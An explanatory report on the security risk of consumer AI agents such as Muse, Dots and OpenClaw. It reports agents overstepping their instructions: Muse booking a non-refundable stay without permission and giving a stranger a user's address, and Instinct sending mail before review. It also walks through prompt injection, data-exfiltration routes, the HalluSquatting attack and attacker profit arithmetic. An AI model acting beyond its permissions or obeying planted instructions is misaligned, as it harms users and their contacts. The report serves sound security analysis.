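# Will consumer AI agents cause a wave of security incidents? The forecasts, the known flaws and how to measure the rate

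## What consumer AI agents are and what counts as a security incident

A consumer AI agent is a program for individuals in which a language model acts through the user's own accounts, files or devices. It can sort mail, book a table, haggle over a second-hand keyboard or buy groceries, and some agents keep working after the user has put the phone away. These agents reached millions of people in 2026. Many security researchers expect a wave of security incidents to follow, meaning a sustained rise in how often users are harmed rather than a rise in headlines. Others think the warnings go beyond the evidence, and some expect the agents' own mistakes to do more damage than attackers. The dispute is hard to follow without defined terms, because people use "AI agent attack" for anything from an unexploited bug to an emptied bank account.

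### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Chatbots and AI agents run on the same language models. A chatbot takes a message, writes a reply and stops. An agent runs the model in a loop, so it can take further steps when the user isn't looking, according to the Associated Press article *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, published in the Los Angeles Times.

On each turn of the loop, the agent's software sends the model the user's request, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. A tool is an ordinary program that does one job, such as searching an inbox, opening a web page or submitting a payment. The model then writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

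Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday. The model checks the user's calendar, which shows a meeting until six, then searches the web, opens a restaurant's booking page, fills in the form and reports back. It makes half a dozen choices from that one-sentence request, and much of the text that shapes them comes from other people, including the sender of the calendar invitation and the author of the restaurant's website.

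Stored logins let agents act on those choices in the user's name. Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can sign in to websites with passwords from 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). They can also pay for things, although the user confirms every payment. Agents also keep a memory between tasks, which can be hard to delete selectively. To clear a Dot's memory, a user has to delete the Dot itself, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

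These agents can also work while the user is away. A Dot monitors connected mail and calendars and acts without a prompt. Muse, Meta's agent, keeps working after the user closes the app and asks the user when it needs approval. Meta requires approval for important actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026).

### The products and how many people use them

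The first was OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025 as Warelay and renamed several times before settling on its present name at the end of January 2026. It is free, open-source and self-hosted, meaning that users run it on their own machine or server. They connect it to an outside model, such as Claude or GPT, and give it orders through a messaging app like Telegram or Signal. They can also install third-party add-ons, called skills, that give the agent new abilities. Each skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions. Steinberger told AFP in March that he had deliberately not made the program simpler, so that people would stop and read about the risks (Khaleej Times, *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats*, 2026). Version 2.0, released in August, made it quicker to install.

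The agents that followed in 2026 are company-run, meaning they operate on the provider's computers and the user only signs up. Instinct, from the startup Spear Street Technology, began in February as a private test among about 200 friends and relatives of its founder, Noah Shinn. In August each user got five invitations to hand out, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* (2026). Instinct has no app of its own. People text or call it, and it was still invite-only in November, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026).

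Meta launched Muse on September 8 with a free tier. Each Muse agent has its own virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer) in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI introduced Dots the same month for its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers in early December. A Dot can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

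A company that runs an agent can fix a flaw for all its users in an afternoon, but a fault in its own systems can also affect them all. Owners of self-hosted agents each have to install the fix themselves, and some won't.

The published user figures count different things. For Muse, Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports a running total that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave investors. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports weekly users, based on internal data.

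| Agent | Latest figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | over 3 million (April 2026) | "users", on the project's own claim, with no stated basis | Khaleej Times |
| Instinct | over 100,000 (mid-September 2026) | people who had used it by then, according to one unnamed source | Al Bayan |
| Muse | over 10 million (October 2026) | set-ups in the US and Canada since launch | Engadget |
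| Muse | over 4 million a week (about October 1, 2026) | active users of any sort | The Information |
| Muse | over 3 million a week (about October 1, 2026) | active users who gave it at least one prompt | The Information |
| Dots | no count | OpenAI's figure of over 100 million covers everyone who pays for ChatGPT | Mediasat |

Reuters also reported, in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, that Muse had more than 10 million downloads and that around a quarter of the people who had set up accounts came back each day. That makes roughly 2.5 million daily users. Muse's user count could therefore be 10 million, 4 million or 2.5 million, and dividing incidents by the largest figure makes it look about four times safer than dividing by the smallest. The smallest isn't obviously right either, because an agent that its owner has forgotten about may still have access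 to a mailbox.

The OpenClaw figure is the weakest. Nobody has to register to install open-source software, so it is hard to see how anyone could count the people who have installed it, let alone those who still use it.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the site's database runs it.

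A harmless case shows the mechanism:

1. A user asks her agent to summarize the morning's mail.
2. The agent's software fetches the messages. One is a newsletter from a garden center. At the bottom, in small print, a sentence asks any AI assistant reading the message to end its summary with a kind word about the shop's tulips.
3. The software joins the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into one long sequence and passes it to the model.
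4. The model works from the whole sequence. The line about tulips has the form of an instruction, and nothing in the text dependably marks it as a stranger's.
5. The summary comes back with a remark that the tulips are lovely this year. The user supposes that her agent thought of it.

The garden center only sent her an email, which anyone can do. It didn't access her account or guess a password. If the small print had instead contained an instruction to forward her password-reset messages, and the agent had permission to forward mail, the five steps would have happened the same way.

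The weak point is the joining in step 3. Language models are useful because they follow written instructions, but Willison argues that they can't reliably decide which ones to follow based on where they came from. In a 2025 Google paper that he reviews in the same newsletter, Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive acknowledge that current models don't rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. They add that each turn of an agent's loop is another chance for planted text to get in, and that if the agent saves a planted instruction to its memory as a "fact", the instruction can steer unrelated tasks weeks later.

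A planted request doesn't always work. The same model may follow it on one run and not on the next, and a provider can make this less likely by warning the model about such text or by filtering what it reads. Vendors advertised that their filters caught 95% of attacks, but in June 2025 Willison called that a failing grade in web security, since an attacker can keep rewording the request until one version gets through.

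People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to produce something its maker has forbidden. In prompt injection the user is the victim, and may only have asked for a summary.

### The lethal trifecta

A planted instruction can make an agent leak private data if the agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can put an instruction in content the agent reads, telling it to collect private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

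A mailbox gives a personal assistant all three, because it is full of private data, strangers can write to it, and it sends messages. Requiring the user's approval for outgoing mail blocks only the obvious way to leak data. An agent can also leak it by fetching an image from a web address that contains the stolen text, or by showing the user a link to click. When researchers report such a leak, vendors usually block that particular method, and Willison acknowledges that most have done so promptly. He worries about users who combine tools from several vendors, because no single vendor can then see or fix the combination. OpenClaw users with a handful of add-ons fit this description fairly well.

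The trifecta is a test for data theft only. An agent with no way to send data out can still obey a planted order to delete files. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, proposes a broader rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no means of triggering any action with consequences. Willison quotes this rule with approval. It is sound, but an agent that followed it strictly could not act on what a stranger's email said, which is a good part of what people want an assistant for.

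### From flaw to harm

Pip is an invented self-hosted agent that reads its users' mail. It fetches the pictures in a message from whatever web address the message gives, and any text included in that address is sent out with the request. This is a *flaw*, a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. One of Pip's developers notices it, and no user has been harmed.

A university researcher then opens her own Pip account, fills it with fake bank statements and sends it a message with a planted instruction. A fake account number appears on her server. This is a *demonstrated exploit*, meaning a working attack with no victim.

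A month later, a fraudster sends a similar message to 5,000 people who run Pip. Each message is an *attempt*, a hostile act by a real attacker, whether or not it succeeds. The developers have by now released a fix, and nothing leaks on 4,999 of the machines.

The last machine belongs to a man who never updates his software. His real account number goes to the fraudster, who takes $900. That is *realized harm*, a loss of money, data, access or safety to a real person or organization. The theft is the only *security incident* in the story, if the term means an event in which someone misuses an agent's access, or the agent exceeds it, and realized harm follows. A newspaper could have published an alarming but accurate story at any point from the Tuesday on.

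Real reports need to be sorted the same way. Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT in 2023 onward, in which he had seen planted instructions used to extract data. Researchers' findings of this kind are demonstrated exploits. Khaleej Times reported in April that Unit 42, the research division of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found hidden instructions for agents on websites, including an order to delete a database. Those are attempts, and they are not evidence that any agent obeyed. Some cases are hard to classify even with the available facts. A Meta employee's Muse sent him two bank balances that weren't his, and Reuters could not establish whether they belonged to another customer or the model had made them up, according to The Straits Times. This was a data leak if the balances were another customer's, but nobody lost anything if the model made them up.

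### Attacks, mistakes and AI-assisted crime

Pip's user suffered an attack on his agent, but an agent can also do harm when nobody attacks it. Such a *no-attacker incident* involves no exploit or attempt. In one of the internal complaints that Reuters reviewed for The Straits Times' article, another Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If the account is right, this was a no-attacker incident, because the agent went beyond its instructions and the booking cost money.

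Other mistakes don't clearly count as security incidents. Al Bayan reports that Instinct sent an email for the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton before showing it to her, and that she then disconnected her mailbox. The agent overstepped, but the message was ordinary and she suffered no evident loss. Muse agreed a sale on Facebook Marketplace for Matt Robb, a Toronto reviewer of consumer gadgets, and gave his home address to a stranger, who turned up late at night. This plainly made Robb less safe. Whether Muse exceeded its access is less clear, because he had granted it "always allow" permission but assumed it would still check with him first, as he told the AP in the Los Angeles Times story.

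The victim may also be someone who never installed an agent. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, points out in the same story that an agent reading a user's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, whether or not they agreed to it. If those messages leak, that is realized harm to the people who sent them.

The forecasts about consumer agents concern attacks on those agents and the agents' own mistakes. Crimes in which people use AI as a tool against others are a separate category. A gang that has a model write its phishing emails, or sets an agent to probe a hospital's network, may do great damage, but its victims needn't own an agent and would be no safer if Muse and OpenClaw had never existed. Such crimes tend to be reported alongside hijacked assistants, so a surge in them could be mistaken for the predicted wave.

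## The case that a wave of attacks is coming

### The forecasts

Simon Willison made the most specific forecast. On a podcast in January 2026, he predicted a "Challenger disaster" within a year for the security of coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. He was referring to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. NASA had data showing that cold weather worsened damage to the rocket seals, but it kept launching because earlier flights had returned safely.

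In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) describes the worst version as a worm, an attack that copies itself from machine to machine. A planted instruction would take over a developer's agent and add itself to the software packages that the developer publishes. He also admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months and that each time it doesn't happen. In May, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, he extended the worry to a consumer agent, Google's newly announced Gemini Spark, which connects to a user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive. He thought it could be a "top candidate" for the disaster he had predicted unless Google had made it completely secure.

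The Challenger comparison comes from the security researcher Johann Rehberger's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red in December 2025. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" for the way organizations get used to breaking their own safety rules when nothing goes wrong. Rehberger applies the idea to companies that let unreliable model output trigger real actions. In his worst case, an attacker trains a hidden behavior, called a backdoor, into a model, and on certain days it makes agents in many products run the attacker's commands. He doesn't predict when this would happen.

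Steve Newman compared AI agents to Windows 95 in *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* (Second Thoughts, 2025). Windows 95 let any program do anything to any file, because thousands of older programs relied on that freedom. Microsoft and the antivirus companies could only block one trick at a time. When scanners began to look for program files that had grown longer, the Chernobyl virus evaded them by hiding in unused gaps inside the files, and by one estimate it infected sixty million computers. Microsoft never fixed the design and instead spent years moving its customers to a different operating system.

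Newman thinks agents, too, are insecure because people want them to do almost anything. He grants that defenders now spot malicious patterns much faster than Microsoft did in 1995. But engineers then already knew how to build a secure operating system, while nobody now knows how to build a secure language model. The best designs so far either restrict what an agent can do or only make attacks harder.

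Warnings specifically about consumer agents followed the launches of Muse and Dots. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (October 2026), cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says the agents' security and privacy are far from ready. Lynette Owens of TrendLife, a consumer education group, says in the same article that prompt injections are on the rise, but neither she nor Kovetz gives a figure or a date.

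### The argument and its weak points

These forecasts rest on much the same argument, which has five premises:

- Models don't reliably separate instructions from data.
- Users give agents wide permissions.
- One attack can work on many copies of an agent.
- More users make an attack pay better.
- Each uneventful month makes people less careful.

The best recent evidence on how well models separate instructions from data is work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison reviewed in June. An agent's software puts tags around each part of a prompt to mark where it came from. The researchers found that models rely more on a passage's style than on its tags, so a model can mistake text that imitates its private reasoning for the reasoning itself. When they reworded such text so that it no longer resembled the model's reasoning, a change a human reader would hardly notice,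 average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

Training seems to be suppressing this weakness, which would make it matter less. Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", where a second model checks each action, and none of the 720 injection attempts succeeded. Volunteers also sent about 6,000 emails to one man's OpenClaw agent to try to extract a secret, and none worked. But later in August, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that by his count worked 80% of the time. A malicious file archive made a harmless-looking command run hostile code, without the model ever obeying a planted instruction. So the usual premise, that agents will obey planted instructions, looks weaker than it did in 2025, but attackers may not need agents to obey them.

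The claim about wide permissions is easier to support. Willison says he and many others run coding agents with almost complete control of the machine. Chris Franco, a New York entrepreneur, told CBS News that he lets Muse and another agent go through his Gmail, including sensitive family matters, and that he thinks the benefits outweigh the risk.

People approve things by reflex, which weakens the defense Meta and OpenAI would offer, that their agents ask before they spend money. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Paid testers may be more careless than people protecting their own money, and Anthropic was using the result to promote auto mode, which it says would have blocked 89% of those commands. Still, if the numbers are even roughly right, asking the user is a poor safeguard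 and an automatic check is a better one. OpenAI offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT, but users have to turn it on, and OpenAI's security chief says it isn't meant for everyone.

Rehberger argues that attacks often transfer between products because the industry relies on so few models. This concentration also helps defenders, because a company that runs an agent can fix it for all users at once. Anthropic did this in July, after Ayush Paul showed that a website could make Claude spell out a user's name, city and employer by following a trail of links. Some attacks are harder to fix. Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document so that Copilot, Microsoft's assistant in Word, would copy them into any new document it drafted from that one, and the new document could then spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days' notice,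 and Willison found no fix that covered the whole class of attack.

The premise about payoff rests mostly on arithmetic, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to prepare, works on one agent in 1,000 and earns $100 from each victim. Against 100,000 agents, about the number of people who had tried Instinct by September, it brings in $10,000 from 100 victims, so the attacker loses money. Against 4 million, roughly Muse's weekly users, it brings in $400,000. Meta would have to make the attack 20 times less likely to work for the attacker to only break even. Attacks can therefore become more profitable as the number of users grows, even if defenses improve.

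Willison and Newman both used low adoption in 2025 to explain why attacks hadn't come. That explanation is weakening now that millions of people have these agents. If attacks remain rare through, say, 2027, people who expect a wave will need another explanation, perhaps that criminals earn more from ordinary phishing. Newman would reply that viruses took 10 to 15 years to become a serious problem after personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s. He expects the problem to develop faster with agents, but Muse and Dots are only three months old. There is already a little money in attacking agents. Unit 42 found two OpenClaw skills that abused users' agents for the financial gain of the skills' developers.

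The premise about carelessness is the most awkward of the five because it treats an uneventful year, normally some evidence of safety, as a reason to worry more. A forecaster who reasons this way can never be proved wrong. Rehberger's answer is that NASA had the seal data as well as the run of safe flights, and ignored the data. He thinks the equivalent data for agents are the steady supply of demonstrated exploits and the cases in which agents wiped a hard drive or a production database with no attacker involved. That is a fair reply, but it supports a narrower claim, that quiet months aren't a reason to dismiss specific warnings. Neither he nor Willison measured whether people are getting less careful. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August, but whether that was growing carelessness or justified confidence depends on how good its tests were.

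### How an attack could spread without choosing its victims

An attacker who wants many victims has usually had two poor options. To send emails or calendar invitations, the attacker needs a list of recipients, and many agents don't read either. A web page can reach anyone's agent, but few agents visit obscure pages, and popular ones are hard to break into. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, published in July 2026, Spira, Cohen and colleagues describe a way around these limits that they call HalluSquatting.

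The attack uses the tendency of language models to invent names, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker picks something that many people are asking agents to fetch, such as a newly popular project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
2. A GitHub address contains the owner's name and the project's name, but users tend to give only the project's. The model has to supply the owner, and for a new project it often makes one up. The attacker finds out which invented name comes up most.
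3. The attacker registers that name and puts a project with planted instructions there.
4. A stranger asks an agent for the popular project. The model produces the same wrong name, and the agent downloads the attacker's version, reads the instructions and may carry them out.

Many of these agents can run commands on their owner's computer, so an attacker could use the instructions to take control of it. Criminals use networks of hijacked computers, called botnets, to spread ransomware, mine cryptocurrency or knock websites offline. SecurityWeek points out that the size of a botnet built this way would depend on how often AI tools generate the name the attacker has registered.

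Spira and colleagues first tested the models alone, sending 9,000 requests to six of them. The requests covered ten projects from 2025 that were trending at the time and five much older ones. The models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for the new projects and 0.9% of the time for the old ones, probably because only the old ones were in their training data. Many of the wrong names were already taken, but 27% of the answers about new projects gave an owner's name that anyone could have registered.

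They then tested the whole attack on finished products. Six coding assistants downloaded the wrong copy of one project and carried out the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, with 20 trials for each version of the attack. The researchers tested OpenClaw and two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, with a skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. The attack worked in 40% to 100% of those trials, depending on the model and the attacker's goal, with ten trials each. Attackers might need only a few names, because a single unregistered name accounted for 38 of 40 attempts across four models to install ClawHub's second most downloaded skill.

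The OpenClaw results presumably overstate how often the assistant would settle on an unregistered name for an ordinary skill. In the widest test, it did so in 127 of 140 attempts, but the researchers had picked the 14 skills for their awkward names. Seven contained a word that the assistant tended to drop, and the other seven had a display name that didn't match the name in ClawHub's index. Searching the web before downloading is also an easy defense. The command-line version of the coding assistant Cursor got the right project 93.4% of the time when it searched first, compared with less than 1% when it didn't.

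Outside the laboratory, the researchers showed little more than that they could register the names. They uploaded harmless copies of the originals and added the hostile instructions only on their own machines, so they never found out whether GitHub or ClawHub would have caught a malicious upload. ClawHub told them that it scans skills and blocks bad ones. Spira and colleagues reply that others have easily beaten such scanners, and Unit 42 did find a real skill that had got past two of them with an inflated file size. It is also unclear how often real users phrase requests the way the attack needs. The researchers tested no company-run personal agent, and neither Muse nor Dots had launched at the time.

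GitHub replied that the problem wasn't a security risk on its side. OpenClaw closed the report because its rules treat a skill as trusted once the user has installed it. Anthropic and Cursor pointed to exclusions in their reward programs. ClawHub said it was considering reserving the most likely wrong names.

### How the forecasts have done

Only Willison has given deadlines, so only his forecasts can be scored. In about mid-2025 he said on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud that he was "very confident" of a headline-grabbing breach within six months. No such breach happened in that time, and in December Willison (2025) was still asking whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline case that had caused real economic harm.

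The January 2026 forecast has less than a month left to run. Willison returned to the same podcast in late July and reviewed some of their predictions with the hosts, but he gave no verdict on this one in his note on the episode (Willison, 2026). On August 8 he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year, so he evidently didn't think it had come true yet.

He never defined a Challenger disaster. Taken at its word, the forecast seems to need a coding agent, a prompt injection and enough harm to make headlines. Four events that Willison wrote about in 2026 come near enough to check:

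| Event | Coding agent? | Prompt injection? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered release of Cline, a coding assistant (early 2026) | Yes | Yes | Unrequested software on users' machines |
| Instagram takeovers (reported in June) | No, a Meta support chatbot | Barely, since the hackers simply asked for access | People lost control of their accounts |
| UK AI Security Institute tests (July) | Agents in a hacking test | Yes, but the agents themselves tried it on outsiders | None known |
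| Self-copying instructions in Word (July) | No, Copilot for Word | Yes | None, as it was a demonstration |

The Cline incident came closest to the disaster Willison forecast. Cline's developers had Claude Code sort incoming bug reports, and the researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in a report's title could start a chain of steps ending in the theft of the keys used to publish Cline. He told the developers, who were slow to act, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version. It only installed OpenClaw, but a more harmful payload could have made this the disaster. Willison doesn't claim that it was. In May, two months after writing about Cline, he described the disaster as something "we still haven't seen", though one could argue that Cline counts because it was a real prompt injection attack that spread through a software package. The fairest judgment as of early December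 is that the forecast hasn't come true.

Willison's repeated misses count against his timing more than his reasoning, since the number of agents and what people let them do have both changed since 2025. But anyone who predicts the same event every six months will probably be right eventually, so being right wouldn't show that Willison knew when it was coming.

Even if Willison's prediction came true, it would also be weak evidence about consumer agents. Developers who use coding agents have command lines and publishing keys, while a typical Muse user has a mailbox and a credit card. OpenClaw falls in between because it can do household errands and also run commands on its owner's machine. Willison also predicts one event rather than a wave. A worm might hit thousands of developers in a day and never return, while small thefts involving consumer agents could increase every month without any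 of them making the news.

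## The case that the warnings are overstated

### Who holds this view

Hardly any named expert says outright that consumer agents are safe. The sceptics on record argue more narrowly that people worry too much about prompt injection. The blogger chasepd, in *prompt injection is overrated*, argues that its severity is inflated and that most of the cases with real impact are really traditional software flaws. Hanah-Marie Darley, in *Prompt Injection Isn’t the Main Problem in AI Agent Security*, says prompt injection is easy to demonstrate but thinks it doesn't determine most outcomes. A column in SC Media, *AI agents have broken the security perimeter*, predicts that most failures will look mundane, such as an agent passing data to the wrong system. All three would still expect agents to cause trouble in other ways.

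The sceptics' better evidence is that little has happened so far. In 2025 a Google security manager told Wired that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Newman, who reported the remark in Second Thoughts, knew of none except those by a few researchers who hid requests for praise in their papers. Attempts have appeared since, though Google found that many of those on public web pages were harmless pranks. Even SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, which urges companies to defend themselves, calls the threat "still mostly theory" because the best-known examples are research demonstrations.

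Having few incidents early on doesn't show that they will stay rare. The best reason to think they might comes from security economics, mainly from the work of Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research. They wrote about stolen passwords and ordinary malware years before anyone had an AI agent, so this report is extending their arguments to agents, and they might not agree with how it does so.

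### Why most flaws go unexploited

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) cites estimates that fewer than 5% of internet users had an account hijacked each year, even though most of the roughly two billion users ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% reused passwords across accounts. If a person's security were only as good as its weakest link, criminals should have been robbing nearly everyone.

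Their answer is that the weakest link matters when one attacker is after one person. That attacker can study the target and go for whatever is easiest. A criminal who attacks millions of people can't afford to study any of them, so he picks one method, tries it on everybody and lives off the average. In simplified notation, his expected profit is:

profit = (1 − F) × (sum of p × G over everyone attacked) − C

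Here F is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, p is the chance that a particular user falls for the attack, G is what the attacker would gain from that user, and C is the cost of attacking the whole group. Careful users add almost nothing to the sum. If there are enough of them, the attack loses money, so criminals drop it and careless users are spared too.

Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank account whose $100 looks easy to steal because the owner's password is her dog's name. Suppose that 1% of people choose such a password, that a script can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. Others who try the same trick get into the same account, so if 100 attackers split the money, each earns an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

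Criminals may also ignore a profitable attack because something else pays better. Researchers once found a way to use European chip cards without knowing the PIN, but criminals had little need for it while European shops accepted American cards that had no PIN. The sceptics' best point about agents may be that even if Muse is vulnerable, criminals have little reason to attack it unless doing so pays better than ordinary phishing, which they already know how to do.

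One part of the argument weakens the sceptics' case. Florêncio and Herley think people can get away with bad habits if those habits vary, since each is then too rare to be worth exploiting. Consumer agents lack that variety because so many of them share the same few models.

### A hijacked shopping agent

The hypothetical attack that brought in $400,000 from 4 million agents left out most of these obstacles. Suppose a criminal spends the same $20,000 on preparation, this time to make shopping agents pay $100 for a worthless item. The figures below are also invented.

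| Stage | Assumption | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | A million agents read the planted text | 1,000,000 agents |
| Obedience | One agent in 1,000 follows it | 1,000 orders |
| Approval | Half the users approve the purchase | 500 orders |
| Fraud checks | Banks block 60% of the payments | 200 payments, or $20,000 |
| Reversal | Banks claw back half the money in time | $10,000 |
| Cashing out | A helper keeps 10% | $9,000 |

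The criminal loses $11,000. Without the last four stages he would have made $80,000.

The criminal could still profit by running the attack three times, since most of his cost is in the preparation. But Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that mass attacks are hard to hide and alert both defenders and rival criminals. Meta could fix the flaw for every Muse user before the second attack. OpenClaw's owners would take longer, so he might manage all three attacks there, although he would have fewer agents to target.

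*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that bank transfers that need only a password must be reversible. A US rule, Regulation E, limits what consumers can lose to unauthorized electronic transfers to $50, and most banks cover even that. They could hardly afford to if a password were enough to move money irreversibly, because any customer could send her savings to a second account of her own, report a theft and have the bank repay her.

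Thieves get around this with money mules, people they recruit to receive stolen money and forward it irreversibly. In the paper's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires the thief $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes $9,000 back from the mule, so the mule bears the $8,100 loss instead of the victim. Most mules can be used for only one or two transfers, and a Cisco report estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each available mule.

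It's not clear how well this protection carries over to agents. Florêncio and Herley limited their claim to US consumers' bank accounts, and thieves can now receive money in cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse. Banks also look for logins from unusual places, but a hijacked agent pays from its usual one. The user's bank may also dispute that there was any fraud. The attorney Douglas J. Wood told CBS News that if someone gives an agent a card and it overspends, the issuer will argue that the cardholder authorized the spending, and that federal law offers no protection against the loss. He was talking about agents that exceed their instructions, but an issuer could try the same argument about a hijacked one.

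If banks blocked only 20% of the payments in the example and recovered only a tenth of the rest, the criminal would make $12,400, with no change in how often agents obey. So the sceptics' case depends at least as much on banks as on AI companies.

It also covers only crimes that people commit for money. Florêncio and Herley exclude attacks motivated by revenge, curiosity or the wish for fame. They also exclude attackers who use a victim's computer, for instance to send spam, without taking anything from the victim. But unprofitable attacks can still do a lot of harm. Herley mentions a journalist, Matt Honan, who lost his data when attackers broke into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Herley doubts that they could have made much money from it.

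### What happens when AI makes attacks cheaper

The obvious reply is that C is falling. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same arithmetic as Florêncio and Herley and argues that language models will change the numbers. Criminals have had to choose between attacking many people crudely and a few people carefully, because careful attacks take human work. If a model can do that work, a criminal can tailor an attack to each of a million victims. Programs with only a few thousand users also become worth attacking, because finding a flaw in them costs less.

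One of the main obstacles Herley describes for criminals is the difficulty of working out whom to attack. In his example, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The criminal therefore has to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among good targets than among everyone else. A model that can read a person's mail has a much better chance of finding one.

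Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from about 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. A standard scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. It also found material that could be used for blackmail, including an executive's affair with a colleague. The scan cost $1.50 with the standard tool and roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, but the price of a given level of model ability was falling fast. Mistakes also matter less to criminals than to most users of AI. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model made something up, the criminal loses about a tenth of the takings.

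In the shopping example, cutting the preparation cost from $20,000 to $2,000 turns the $11,000 loss into a $7,000 profit. This seriously weakens the sceptics' case but doesn't defeat it. The Enron test measured how well a model sorts through stolen data that the attacker already has. Cheap AI doesn't recruit money mules or stop a bank from reversing a payment. It also makes ordinary phishing and blackmail cheaper, so criminals could use much more AI without having more reason to attack agents.

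Unlike phishing, hijacking an agent might let an attacker hand the search for valuable messages to the agent. It can already read its user's mailbox, and the victim or the provider pays for the computing time.

### Predictions that no event could refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) criticizes security warnings because they can't be disproved. A successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but nothing can prove it secure, because a system that has survived so far may fail tomorrow. Herley had used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Even another fifteen years without incident wouldn't refute the claim that somebody will guess it.

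The same is true of any prediction without a deadline. Changing "will" to "can" doesn't make it more testable, since it then means only that nobody has made the event impossible. Adding "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't help either, because if no attack comes, the forecaster can say that nobody was motivated enough. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which something observable should happen, so that everyone can see if it doesn't.

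Predictions about agents vary a good deal on this test:

| Prediction | Could anything refute it? |
|---|---|
| Consumer agents are insecure | No |
| A wave of attacks is coming | No, since it has no deadline |
| An attacker could empty your account through your agent | No, short of proof that it is impossible |
| Coding agents will have a "Challenger disaster" within a year (Willison) | Partly, since it has a deadline but no definition of the disaster |
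| Security incidents per agent-month will double between 2026 and 2027 | Yes, if somebody counts both incidents and agents |

A claim that nothing can refute may still be true. The first claim in the table is true in any ordinary sense, because researchers keep hijacking agents. Herley worries about what people do with such claims. New attacks keep adding precautions to the list, no evidence ever removes one, and nobody can say which matter most. Someone who hears that she shouldn't trust an agent with her mail, calendar, files or credit card doesn't learn which to worry about first.

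Sceptics can be just as vague as the people issuing warnings. Calling the warnings "overstated" means little unless they say how many incidents they expect. But sceptics who claim that a particular defense works are easier to prove wrong than the people issuing warnings. For example, a single theft would refute the claim that Muse's approval step prevents theft.

### Who profits from alarm and from reassurance

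Many of the people who warn about agents work for companies that sell protection. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026), a report on two security conferences in August, quotes staff from GitGuardian, Zenity and ClearlyAI, all security vendors. Readers can't always tell who employs the person giving the warning. The "OWASP researcher" in the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) is Ariel Fogel, who contributes to OWASP, a nonprofit project, but works for Pillar Security, an AI security company. CBS News introduced Hed Kovetz as a cybersecurity expert without mentioning that he co-founded Silverfort, which sells identity security.

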